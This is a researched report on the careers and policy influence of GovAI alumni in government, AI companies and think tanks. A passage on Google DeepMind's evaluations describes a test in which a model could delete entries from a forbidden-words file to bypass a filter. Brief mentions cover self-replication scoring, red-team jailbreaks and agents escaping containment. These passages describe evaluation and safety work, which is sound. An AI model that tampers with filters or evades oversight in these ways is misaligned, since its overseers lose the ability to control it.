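In 2023 Politico published two articles on the donors behind AI policy. Laurie Clarke wrote in September that people with ties to effective altruism were shaping Sunak's plans and drawing attention to extreme risks. In October, Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which is separate from GovAI. Critics in the article objected that the fellows would turn lawmakers from present harms to speculative catastrophes, and that licensing rules favoured by some in the network could protect leading AI companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had ties to some of those companies, including Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board.

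Horizon describes itself as non-partisan and its fellowship as a way to bring technical expertise into government. This description addresses the charge of lobbying better than it addresses concerns about a shared outlook. That outlook can still affect which risks a fellow mentions first when a senator asks what to worry about, even if the fellow never promotes a policy.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined where such an outlook might come from. They looked at web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argued that effective altruists, longtermists and researchers on existential risk had merged into one community, whose methods of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. As members of the community move into companies, universities and policy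 organisations, they take its assumptions with them. Ahmed and colleagues distrust this field-building, but the mechanism they describe is close to the one Dafoe recommended in 2020. Their evidence covers how the community forms its beliefs, and they did not measure whether its members advise governments differently from other experts.

GovAI's links with the British government fit part of the criticism. It depends on one main donor and has supplied officials with memos and secondees. It worked with AISI on safety-case research in 2024, and AISI has hired its alumni. In November 2025 GovAI held an event in its London office to look back on the two years since Bletchley, with a line-up that few non-profits of 40 people could assemble. The speakers included Narayan, the minister, and Leung, then the prime minister's adviser. The panel included de Zoete, a former adviser to the prime minister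 who now helps to run AISI.

Secondments come closest to what Politico described in Washington, because donors may keep paying part of the secondee's salary. Once the state hires someone, as it did Leung and Buhl, the donor no longer has any control over their pay. The remaining ties are the training, the friendships and perhaps the hope of returning to the field's non-profits later.

AISI's staffing counts against the idea of a takeover. GovAI alumni are a small minority there, and the leaders came from intelligence, investment, industry and academic science as well as AI governance. Ministers also changed the institute's direction. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it in February 2025, he wrote to a parliamentary committee that it would focus on AI risks with security implications. *Letter AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025) listed fraud and child sexual abuse alongside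 cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons. The first two are present-day crimes, far from the scenarios in Dafoe's 2018 agenda.

Much of the institute's work is also hard to dismiss as ideology, because even people who think human extinction is a fantasy can accept the results. Its red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of a new version of ChatGPT, and it has found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. Beliefs have more influence on what the institute chooses to test. Irving recalls that by the end of his time at AISI, about 80% of his advisory work was on broad questions across its research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risk. Labour economists or civil-rights lawyers would probably have led the institute to other questions, and the critics are right that this choice has consequences.

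Money from AI companies creates a more direct conflict than money from donors. Hogarth had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute, a decision he called expensive. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and meant to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made. Clifford is not a GovAI alumnus, but the same questions apply to anyone who moves between working for a frontier developer and testing its models for the government, as Leung did when she came from OpenAI.

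Rules on shareholdings and outside jobs can deal with those conflicts, but not with shared assumptions, which nobody has to declare. To spot those assumptions, outsiders would need to compare the institute's advice with what other experts would have said, which is difficult because AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

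## Alumni at AI companies

Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, is its most senior alumnus at an AI company and has worked at Google DeepMind since 2021. Five other alumni have taken named posts at Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Microsoft. GovAI also reports that fellows have joined Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, without naming them or describing their jobs. People in such jobs are closer to decisions about training and releasing models than almost any government official. They also depend on pay from the companies whose behaviour GovAI's donors hope to improve.

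### Who went where

Joslyn Barnhart was GovAI's applied research lead when it relaunched as a non-profit in 2021. By late November 2026, GovAI listed Barnhart as a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. Toby Shevlane, a researcher from GovAI's Oxford years, also went to Google DeepMind and was lead author of a 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks. Shevlane has since left and now runs Mantic, an AI forecasting company.

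Two staff members went to Anthropic. Anne le Roux helped set up the independent GovAI and became its head of partnerships, then left in early 2023 to be chief of staff to Anthropic's president. Emma Bluemke, who had turned the fellowship into an organised programme, left about a year later to build new programmes at Anthropic. Both had mainly done organisational work at GovAI, so Anthropic was hiring organisers from the field as well as policy experts.

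Claire Dennis, a former US diplomat and GovAI Research Scholar, now works on AI governance at Microsoft, according to the ERA Fellowship. In its reporting for 2025, GovAI said that one of its scholars had moved to Microsoft, and this was probably Dennis.

| Person | Role at GovAI | Company and post | Type of post | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Founder and director | Google DeepMind, senior director of frontier strategy and governance | Safety governance | Since 2021 |
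| Joslyn Barnhart | Applied research lead | Google DeepMind, senior research scientist | Research | There in November 2026 |
| Toby Shevlane | Researcher | Google DeepMind, research scientist | Research | Has left |
| Anne le Roux | Head of partnerships | Anthropic, chief of staff to the president | General management | From early 2023 |
| Emma Bluemke | Research manager | Anthropic, building new programmes | General management | From about early 2024 |
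| Claire Dennis | Research Scholar | Microsoft, AI governance | Policy or safety governance | Probably from 2025 |

Less is known about alumni at OpenAI. Jade Leung led its governance team before joining the British government, and GovAI wrote in 2024 that former fellows had taken full-time jobs at OpenAI. GovAI did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell what they did or whether they stayed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Dafoe also included Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, among the prominent people who had gone through GovAI. But GovAI listed Brundage as an affiliate in 2021, and this report does not count people as alumni for affiliation alone. It therefore also leaves out William Isaac and Andrew Trask, two GovAI affiliates at Google DeepMind.

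People also move from companies to GovAI. Sam Manning did research at OpenAI before studying the economics of AI at GovAI. Jonas Freund, who leads GovAI's work on how companies manage risk, previously interned on Google DeepMind's public policy team.

### What each kind of post allows

A policy team represents the company to governments. At Google DeepMind, Owen Larter does this as head of frontier policy and public affairs, a separate job from Dafoe's. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Larter (2026) discussed the company's partnerships with national governments and its part in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Someone in a policy job can influence which laws the company supports, but has to defend the company's position even after arguing against it internally.

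Safety-governance staff choose which dangers to test models for, propose which results should trigger extra protection, and advise on whether a model is ready for release. A chief of staff has broader and vaguer influence. The job usually involves managing an executive's time and following up on decisions, which can affect hiring and budgets but doesn't give the person a special say on safety.

A list of employers doesn't show these differences. For a donor who wants safer releases, one person who sets the tests may matter more than several in public affairs, though the latter may have more effect on legislation.

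### What Dafoe's team does

Dafoe first headed DeepMind's work on long-term AI strategy and governance. By July 2024 he was director of frontier safety and governance, overseeing tests for dangerous capabilities, risk assessment and plans for reducing risks, according to a biography he published in *Select Recorded Talks*. His latest title replaces "safety" with "strategy", but that does not show whether he still oversees the testing.

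In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe divided his team's work into three areas. The safety staff test models for dangerous abilities, forecast when new ones will appear and plan how to manage them. This work led to Google's safety framework for its most capable models. The governance staff advise on norms, policies and regulation. The planning staff try to foresee what more powerful AI will require of the company and of society. Dafoe said the team was quite small and relied on colleagues in technical safety, responsibility and policy.

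The tests are meant to measure the most a model can do in a dangerous area. If that maximum is low, the company can conclude that the model is safe in that respect. Testers therefore have to help the model as much as possible, because a weak test would give false reassurance. In Google's Naptime project, which Dafoe cited, models did much better on hacking tasks when researchers gave them tools and room to reason.

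One test measured whether a model understands its own situation. Researchers asked it to write an email containing certain words, while a filter blanked some of them out. The model could look through a mock directory, find the file listing the forbidden words and delete them from the list. In another test, the model had to answer questions about two historical events and could make only one web search. Only one of the events had happened before its training data ended, so to do well, the model had to work out which event it could not know about.

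Dafoe's team scored an early Gemini model on a scale of 1 to 5 in four areas. It got 3 for persuasion, 2 for the skills needed to start new copies of itself, and between 1 and 2 for both hacking and reasoning about itself. Dafoe called the overall scale very subjective. He said he could imagine quite significant hacking abilities within six to 18 months. About a year and a half later, Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of such abilities, so he was roughly right about the timing.

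A company can promise in advance to apply a certain safeguard if tests like these show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that everything then depends on the test being accurate. Dafoe's main answer was staged release, in which Google's own staff use a model first, then a small group of trusted testers, then larger groups. Each stage is a chance to notice something the tests missed. He also wanted researchers to watch how early adopters such as cybersecurity firms use models, although by then a model may have had an ability for months.

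The best reason to want good people on such a team is that much depends on small choices outsiders rarely see, such as how hard to push the model in a test or how long to limit it to trusted testers. But Dafoe described much of the work as advice, which executives can reject.

### The case for working inside

Dafoe informally advised DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg while he ran GovAI. He joined the company because an insider understands its decisions better and can reach more of the people who make them. He was acting on the lesson he drew from the 1946 nuclear negotiations, that a great deal can depend on who takes part.

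He also wanted to strengthen decision-makers who grasp the stakes, care about safety, can build the technology competently and have the wisdom to make hard choices. He thought Hassabis and Legg were extremely impressive in these respects. They were his bosses, so his praise is weak evidence, though he had known both men before he took the job.

Helping a company because its leaders are good is riskier than giving it good advice, because it works only if those leaders stay in charge and no stronger company pushes its rivals to hurry. Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August 2026 to become chairman, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) described delayed models, departing researchers and growing pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hassabis may keep much of his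 influence as chairman, and Dafoe had said he wanted to advise many decision-makers besides the two founders. Still, anyone who joined mainly to advise Hassabis as chief executive had about five years to do so.

An employee can look at a model while the company is still building it, when changes are easier to make and the company hasn't announced a release date. Outsiders can lose access altogether, as the UK AI Security Institute briefly did in 2026.

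### The case against

Critics of this route argue that the company gains expertise and a better reputation while its incentives stay the same. Dafoe's own academic work supports their argument. Before turning to AI, he studied how far people control technological change, and he concluded that history is not simply the sum of everybody's efforts, because a push in one direction may meet an equal push back. He told Wiblin that technology opens a door and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". If one group gains an advantage from a technology, its rivals eventually have to adopt it or lose out.

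If that is right, a careful executive in a competitive industry may end up acting much like a careless one. Dafoe responds to the general problem by looking for places where effort will have a lasting effect. A better test that every company adopts could have such an effect, because it puts no company at a disadvantage. Persuading one company to turn down a valuable contract is much harder.

Reputation matters because a company with a respected safety team can tell legislators that it already has the problem in hand. A hypothetical example shows when this would outweigh the good the team does. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, a law would cut that to 7%, and the law has an even chance of passing. The overall risk is then 8.5%. Now an insider cuts whatever risk there is by a tenth, to 9% without the law and 6.3% with it, but also makes the company look so responsible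 that the law's chance of passing falls to p. The risk in percent becomes

9(1 − p) + 6.3p = 9 − 2.7p.

The insider still does more good than harm as long as p is at least about 19%. If the insider cuts the risk by only a fiftieth, p must be at least about 44%. The objection is therefore strongest against people who improve a company's reputation by working there but change very little.

Companies sometimes use their reputation to support rules. In 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body within the US government, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* collects reactions to the plan, including complaints that it might miss models a company uses only internally and would leave too much power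 with the industry. Dafoe's team advises on such questions, but there is no evidence that it contributed to the proposal.

### The Pentagon contract

Alex Turner, a safety researcher with no known tie to GovAI, has given the fullest public account of an attempt to change Google DeepMind from within. In January 2026, Turner began campaigning against Google's sale of cloud services to parts of the Department of Homeland Security, after federal officers had killed at least two people. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that the campaign grew into an attempt to stop a Pentagon contract.

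More than 250 Google DeepMind employees signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, to fight for restrictions. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts writing 25 pages of alternative contract language and oversight rules and suggesting that Dean lead a review body. Dean did not take up the idea. Turner then wrote to Hassabis, who passed the matter to two senior policy staff. By Turner's account, they did nothing with the proposal before Google signed in April.

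Google's contract with the Pentagon lets the government use Gemini for any lawful purpose, with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). Turner considered the terms even weaker than OpenAI's and resigned.

Turner had technical standing, allies, a detailed proposal and access to the chief executive, which is much of what field-building is supposed to provide. But the campaign lacked anyone both able and willing to block the deal. Google DeepMind's formal protections had also worn away. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* quotes Andreas Kirsch recalling that DeepMind reportedly made an independent ethics board a condition of its sale to Google in 2014. The board met once, informally, in 2015. Google's AI principles ruled out weapons and surveillance in 2018, but the company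 dropped those exclusions in 2025.

Competition worked much as Dafoe's theory predicts. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. Only Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. It also labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. So a company can hold out if its leaders are willing to accept the consequences, which supports Dafoe's emphasis on character. It is unknown whether le Roux or Bluemke influenced Anthropic's decision.

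The episode is a harsh test of an adviser's influence, because a military contract involves far more money and politics than most of a safety-governance team's decisions. An adviser who could not have stopped this deal might still get a weak test repeated or a release delayed by a month, and the public would probably never hear about it. Staff pressure has also succeeded before. In 2018 Google let an earlier Pentagon contract, Project Maven, lapse after thousands of employees protested.

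This time, staff in Britain responded by trying to form a union (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Several employees said publicly that they had resigned over the deal. Dean left in August to start a company. In a note added to the full version of *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner welcomed Dean's departure but acknowledged that no public information linked it to the contract.

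### Resignations and the OpenAI board

Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Earlier departures were closer to GovAI's field. Jan Leike, who co-led research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. Brundage left that October, saying he wanted more independence and freedom to publish.

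Leike's complaint is good evidence for the critics, since he led a safety team and still thought the company had its priorities wrong. Brundage's reasons suggest a less obvious drawback of working inside a company: the employer can limit what an expert says publicly. Resigning restores that freedom and may warn outsiders, but it ends the access that made the job worth taking. Neither case shows what OpenAI would have done if the two had never worked there.

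Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley once had far more formal power over OpenAI than any of these employees. While on GovAI's advisory board, they were also directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. In November 2023 they and two other directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff, many of whom had a financial interest in the company, demanded his return. He was back within days, and Toner and McCauley left OpenAI's board.

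The directors' right to dismiss the chief executive gave them little power once employees threatened to leave with him. People who favor alumni working inside AI companies could conclude that the companies need more staff who share the directors' concerns. Critics could reply that only a law would have worked, because it would not have depended on the staff's approval. The critics' argument seems stronger for decisions that threaten employees' wealth, and the case for working inside seems stronger for everyday choices about testing, where colleagues have less to lose.

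### GovAI's independence from companies

GovAI now studies AI companies, advises them, helps write rules for them and trains some of their future employees. In 2025 its researchers gave companies feedback on their safety frameworks. They also published a critical analysis of policies that let a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released a similar model, and proposed ways for outsiders to check whether companies keep their commitments. That year Markus Anderljung was also helping to draft the EU's code of practice for the AI industry. GovAI hoped to improve its advice to companies considerably in 2026, and planned research on how they could comply with new laws in California, New York and the EU.

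Combining these roles has benefits, because researchers who talk to companies learn what is practical, and a better safety framework can help before any law takes effect. But someone who has commented on a company's framework has a reason to view the result favorably and to want the company to consult them again. Some alumni also have commercial ties through Trajectory Labs, an alumni-founded company that builds safety tests and training environments for frontier developers.

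Besides refusing corporate donations, GovAI manages conflicts of interest mainly through recusal. Its published policy requires people with a moderate conflict to withdraw from a decision, and those with a strong one to also keep their opinions to themselves. *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, which announced GovAI's departure from Oxford, gives the example of a ranking of AI companies by how responsible they are.

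A reader replied that the possibility of future money from a company could bias researchers, even if GovAI had never taken any. The argument is stronger for jobs. A fellow who hopes to work at Anthropic cannot easily recuse themselves from their own project on Anthropic, and GovAI presents jobs at such companies as a success of the programme. The published policy has no rule about future employers. A strict ban would be a mistake, since placing people is part of GovAI's purpose, but supervisors could at least ask fellows which companies they are applying to.

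GovAI also told that reader that most of its policy work had been "(small c) conservative" and had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation. This is weak reassurance, because a group afraid of offending companies would do the same. GovAI's later work is better evidence of independence, since its researchers have discussed licences for frontier models and argued that regulators should supervise the companies that build them. But Leung and Brundage, both at OpenAI at the time, co-wrote the 2023 paper that considered licences, and established companies can benefit from rules that burden newcomers.

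GovAI's board no longer includes anyone GovAI describes as representing industry. Toner and McCauley could now be biased against OpenAI rather than for it, and the recusal rules should cover that too. Dafoe's role should be clearer to outsiders. The Oxford Martin School's page *Allan Dafoe* still lists him as a GovAI board member, though he stepped down in 2024. In May 2026, GovAI's own conflict-of-interest page still described him as chair of its advisers and Effective Ventures as its sponsor.

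These are small lapses, and the page at least disclosed Dafoe's job at DeepMind. A bigger gap is that GovAI's report for 2025 does not name the companies whose safety frameworks its researchers commented on. If GovAI published their names, readers could compare how it writes about the companies it advises with how it writes about other companies.

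## Alumni in think tanks, universities and new organisations

Unlike many officials and company employees, researchers at think tanks and universities can usually publish their own views. They can also hire and teach, so one fellowship might eventually produce several experts, which matters to donors who fund people. But a fellowship might instead move existing experts between employers without adding new ones.

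### Three confirmed posts

Lennart Heim left GovAI for RAND, a large American think tank that does much of its research for the US government. Just Security's page on him lists him as head of compute research in RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center and a professor at its graduate school. GovAI still listed him at RAND in late November 2026, so he has stayed with the subject he picked as a newcomer. He has also kept publishing with his old colleagues. His GovAI page includes papers on how countries could share AI's economic benefits and how outsiders could check that companies follow their own safety frameworks.

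In 2024, GovAI wrote that one of its first Research Scholars led a team at Demos, a British think tank. This was almost certainly Elizabeth Seger, who is now a senior policy adviser at the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's policy organisation. At GovAI she was lead author of a 2023 report on whether developers should release their most capable models for anyone to download and modify. The report found that open releases had brought large benefits, but argued that the risks might outweigh the benefits for some models likely to appear soon.

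As a Research Scholar in 2025, Amelia Michael compared the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The totals were about the same, and energy was cheaper in the United States. Michael now studies robotics policy at the Center for Technology and Statecraft.

All three are still GovAI affiliates or adjunct fellows, which is the main reason outsiders can find them. Alumni who lost touch with GovAI, or came to disagree with it, are much harder to trace.

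### Destinations without names

For most other think tanks, GovAI has said that alumni went there but not who they were. The table separates alumni from people with some other connection to GovAI.

| Organisation | What it works on | GovAI alumni | Other ties to GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Public policy and security | Lennart Heim | Kevin Wei, a RAND fellow, later joined GovAI |
| Tony Blair Institute | Advice to governments | Elizabeth Seger | |
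| Center for Technology and Statecraft | Technology policy | Amelia Michael | |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Technology and national security | Unnamed | Helen Toner leads it and sits on GovAI's board |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Extreme risks, mainly in UK policy | Unnamed, from 2025 | Affiliates Hamish Hobbs and Jess Whittlestone |
| Institute for Law & AI | Legal research | Unnamed, from 2025 | Affiliate Cullen O'Keefe |
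| Foundation for American Innovation | Technology policy, from the political right | Unnamed, from 2025 | Published a paper by GovAI's Sam Manning |
| Safe AI Forum | International dialogue on AI safety | Unnamed, from 2025 | Proposed projects for GovAI fellows |
| AI Now Institute | The power of technology companies | Unnamed, by 2024 | |

Hobbs directs AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and may be the former scholar GovAI had in mind, but GovAI lists him only as an affiliate. O'Keefe directs research at the Institute for Law & AI and co-wrote GovAI's 2023 paper on regulating frontier models, but he too is listed only as an affiliate.

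The Georgetown centre shows how easily such lists can mislead. An advertisement for GovAI's policy course says that its "alumni, affiliates, and staff" have worked at the centre, at the Heritage Foundation and at several other think tanks. For Georgetown, that would be true even if Toner were the only one. GovAI says elsewhere that alumni have gone to the centre, but doesn't name any. *Next steps for departing research scholars*, from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), names Ashwin Acharya as someone who went there. But Acharya came from FHI's own training scheme, so counting every Oxford researcher who moved to Georgetown would credit GovAI with FHI's work.

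### New organisations

Another of the first Research Scholars founded an organisation for dialogue between American and Chinese researchers on AI governance. GovAI names neither the founder nor the organisation, though the description fits the Safe AI Forum. Some of GovAI's 2025 fellows went to work at the forum, which has also proposed projects for Applied Track fellows, according to GovAI's advertisement for 2027. Future Impact's *AI Policy*, a list of projects in another training programme, lists two of the forum's staff, Saad Siddiqui and Isabella Dunn, as studying conditional commitments between states.

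A dialogue between researchers can keep experts in contact who might later advise their governments, which is close to what Dafoe had in mind when he wrote about nuclear weapons. The dialogue itself cannot bind either government. An alumnus who sets one up is also doing work that no employer was advertising.

Miro Pluckebaum founded the Singapore AI Safety Hub. He was a programme specialist at GovAI in November 2025, but GovAI's team page no longer listed him a year later, so he now seems to be an alumnus. Including the hub, Mantic and Trajectory Labs, alumni have founded at least three organisations, or four with the dialogue body. Two of the four are companies that sell forecasts and safety tests, and the other two do public-interest work.

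### Back at Oxford

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) now does much of the work that GovAI did at Oxford until it left in 2021. AIGI is part of the Oxford Martin School, not the Faculty of Philosophy, and shares a major funder with GovAI.

The two groups share people too. AIGI's director, Robert Trager, also leads GovAI's work on international governance. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at AIGI, was on GovAI's board when it published its report for 2025. Pluckebaum helped AIGI with strategy and research management while he worked for GovAI. Henry de Zoete advised AIGI before he became a director of the UK AI Security Institute. AIGI is therefore more a sister organisation than one that alumni built after leaving GovAI.

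A university can still do things that GovAI cannot. In its autumn newsletter, AIGI (2025) welcomed seven doctoral students in technical AI governance, which includes how one country could verify that another is keeping an agreement on AI. It also hired two postdoctoral researchers, one with a doctorate on random graphs and the other on quantum networks. Fazl Barez taught AIGI's first course on AI safety in the engineering department to a larger audience than expected, and some of those students had probably never considered a governance fellowship.

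GovAI says that the 40% of fellows not included in its 60% placement figure are mostly in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields a year after the fellowship. Those who start a doctorate may return to AI governance with much deeper knowledge, so a count at 12 months probably understates how many eventually work in the field. It would also miss the departure of anyone who takes a job in the field and leaves after 18 months.

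### How one expert becomes several

An alumnus who runs a team chooses whom to hire, sets the topics and trains newcomers, who may later run their own teams. GovAI benefits from some of this work, because its affiliates as well as its staff supervise fellows, and people who once wrote for GovAI can later oversee it. Jeffrey Ding, for example, co-wrote a GovAI paper on Chinese language models in 2023 and joined the board the next year.

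The size of the effect depends on whether the people an alumnus trains are new to the field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one trained person in ten goes on to run a team and that each team leader trains four others. If all four are newcomers, 100 fellows lead to 40 more experts, those 40 lead to 16 more, and the total eventually reaches

100 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 167.

If only one of the four is a newcomer and the others had already trained elsewhere in the field, the total is

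100 ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 111.

The gain falls from 67 people to 11, though every team leader was just as busy in both cases.

GovAI trained Heim, who went on to lead compute research in RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Kevin Wei was a fellow in the same centre from 2023 to 2025, according to RAND's *Kevin Wei*, and wrote a paper with Heim on how to report harms from general-purpose AI. By November 2026 Wei was a Research Scholar at GovAI and held an adjunct post at RAND.

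There is no evidence that Heim hired or supervised Wei. Wei had co-written a paper with GovAI researchers by January 2025 and has a Harvard law degree and a master's in computer science, so GovAI might well have found Wei without RAND's help. The chain shows that people and ideas return to where they started. It is weaker evidence of growth, because Wei was already working in AI governance when GovAI offered the post.

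### New people or the same ones

The best evidence of recirculation is the 22-name author list of Seger's 2023 report on open models. Seger is now at the Tony Blair Institute, and Mackenzie Arnold is managing director for US law and policy at the Institute for Law & AI. Ben Bucknall is a doctoral affiliate of AIGI, which expected him to teach AI governance to other doctoral students in 2026. Michael Aird runs the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which funds GovAI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh sits on GovAI's board. A minister who asked a think tank, a legal institute, an Oxford centre and a philanthropic adviser about open models could hear from four co-authors of the same report.

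Adding up the organisations' publications also makes the field look larger than it is, because some work is counted twice. GovAI and AIGI both list the same expert survey on risk thresholds in their 2025 work. The Institute for Law & AI lists a paper on the scope of AI regulation by Jonas Schuett (now Jonas Freund), which GovAI also included in its 2023 outputs. These double listings are fair, since researchers often have two affiliations.

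Public events bring the same people together. After a series of AI agents escaped containment, the Institute for Law & AI held a discussion in Washington with the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The institute's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* lists among the policy speakers Toner and Arnold, who argued for mandatory incident reporting. The panel was not limited to them, as it also included the director of the host's technology programme, and only a limited number of people can speak on the subject at short notice.

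Open Philanthropy paid for the founding of Toner's centre at Georgetown and has also supported GovAI and Oxford. A researcher could train at GovAI, work at Georgetown and join AIGI without ever leaving organisations that the same funder helped to build. Such a researcher might disagree with the funder on many points but would have little contact with people who reject its priorities altogether.

People also move between training programmes. Claire Dennis came to GovAI after the ERA Fellowship, a fellow from IAPS's 2024 cohort took a job at GovAI under Trager, and Calvin Duff later went from GovAI to IAPS. Each move may have helped the person, but a donor who funds both programmes has paid twice to train one expert.

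Yet the newest cohorts include many people from outside the field. IAPS published short biographies of its 28 fellows for 2026, and only six list an earlier fellowship, seminar or research programme in AI safety or governance. The others include a Marine Corps pilot, a former senior UNESCO official and a German local politician. The biographies may be incomplete, and they cover IAPS rather than GovAI, but new fellows are a better test of the field's openness to outsiders than senior staff are, because the leaders of a small field will nearly always have worked together. AIGI's finance research, led by a former banker, also brings in knowledge that the field lacked.

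The range of people entering the field has widened more than the group guiding its research. Newcomers arrive from many professions, but a fairly small group of supervisors, board members and grant advisers helps decide which questions deserve their time. The alumni's careers support this part of Ahmed and colleagues' criticism best. This concentration of influence also limits how much a government gains by consulting several of these organisations.

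People in the network do work on awkward subjects. Wei co-wrote a 2024 paper on how AI companies shape regulation in their own interests, and GovAI published one in 2023 on how large models could concentrate markets. Some fellows have also taken jobs at organisations with quite different politics. The Foundation for American Innovation approaches technology policy from the right. The AI Now Institute, where some fellows had taken full-time jobs by 2024, is much more concerned with corporate power and present harms than with the catastrophes in Dafoe's research agenda.

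GovAI does not say how many fellows went to AI Now, who they were or whether their views had changed. They may have held those priorities before the fellowship. Even so, a fellow who brings GovAI's training to AI Now probably broadens the range of opinion in the field more than one who joins an organisation whose staff already write papers with GovAI.

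## Which decisions can be traced to GovAI and its alumni

An alumnus can hold an important post without changing any decision, and a paper can shape a law whose drafters never met its authors. Four questions help to judge whether GovAI deserves credit for a decision:

- Did GovAI's people publish the idea before officials or companies adopted it?
- Does the official text cite GovAI's work or copy its wording?
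- Did somebody from GovAI take part in the decision?
- Were other people already proposing the same thing?

The claim that GovAI influenced a decision is weaker if others were already proposing the same thing, because the decision might have been the same without GovAI. Publishing an idea first is only slight evidence of influence, since many ideas precede laws they didn't affect. Wording shared between the publication and the law is stronger evidence. Taking part in the decision is strong evidence, although a participant may have argued for a different outcome.

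| Decision | GovAI published first? | Shared wording? | GovAI person or alumnus involved? | Others proposing it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US compute threshold, October 2023 | Yes | Yes, in the description of dangerous models | None known | Yes |
| EU compute threshold, December 2023 | Yes, with a different number | None known | None known | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Yes, for parts of it | Similar ideas, no known copying | Markus Anderljung, as a vice-chair | Yes |
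| Company safety frameworks, from September 2023 | No | None known | Allan Dafoe at Google DeepMind | Yes |
| Company rules on safety cases, from 2025 | Yes | Only the term, which is much older | Dafoe at Google DeepMind, nobody known at OpenAI | Yes |

### Compute thresholds in Washington

A compute threshold is a rule that applies to an AI model once its developer has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations in total to train it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that theoretical speed, 10,000 of these chips would reach 10^25 operations in a little over five weeks and 10^26 in about a year.

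Regulators like training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, an outsider such as a cloud company can check it, and only well-funded developers reach the highest levels. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, though compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

GovAI's main claim to the idea of regulating the most capable models rests on a July 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. *Frontier AI Regulation* argued that such rules were needed because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after release, and models can spread quickly. It proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. Only four of its 24 authors gave GovAI as an affiliation, though Jade Leung and Joslyn Barnhart were alumni.

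Anderljung and colleagues gave the figure of 10^26 operations as an example in an appendix, and wrote that they had no definite recommendation. They suggested that regulators could presume that models above such a threshold are dangerous, or exempt everything below it. They estimated that the computing alone for a model of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more. Because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same compute, they also suggested lowering the threshold by a formula, much as American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation.

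President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report to the government their plans to train models using more than 10^26 operations, their protections against theft of the finished models, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Both thresholds were provisional, and the commerce secretary had to replace them and regularly update the new ones.

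The matching figure of 10^26 is weak evidence of influence. A drafter who wanted a round power of ten above the largest existing models had perhaps three to choose from, and could easily have picked the same one without seeing the paper. The matching wording is much better evidence. Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of dangerous capabilities: letting a non-expert "design and synthesize" biological or chemical weapons, spreading tailored disinformation, mounting powerful cyberattacks, and "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation".

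*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal article, quotes the order's description of dangerous models as those that could help non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" such weapons, enable powerful cyber operations, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The paper gives the same examples in the same sequence, except that it also includes disinformation. Somebody involved in drafting the order had probably read the paper or a text based on it, although the order and the paper could both have drawn on an earlier document.

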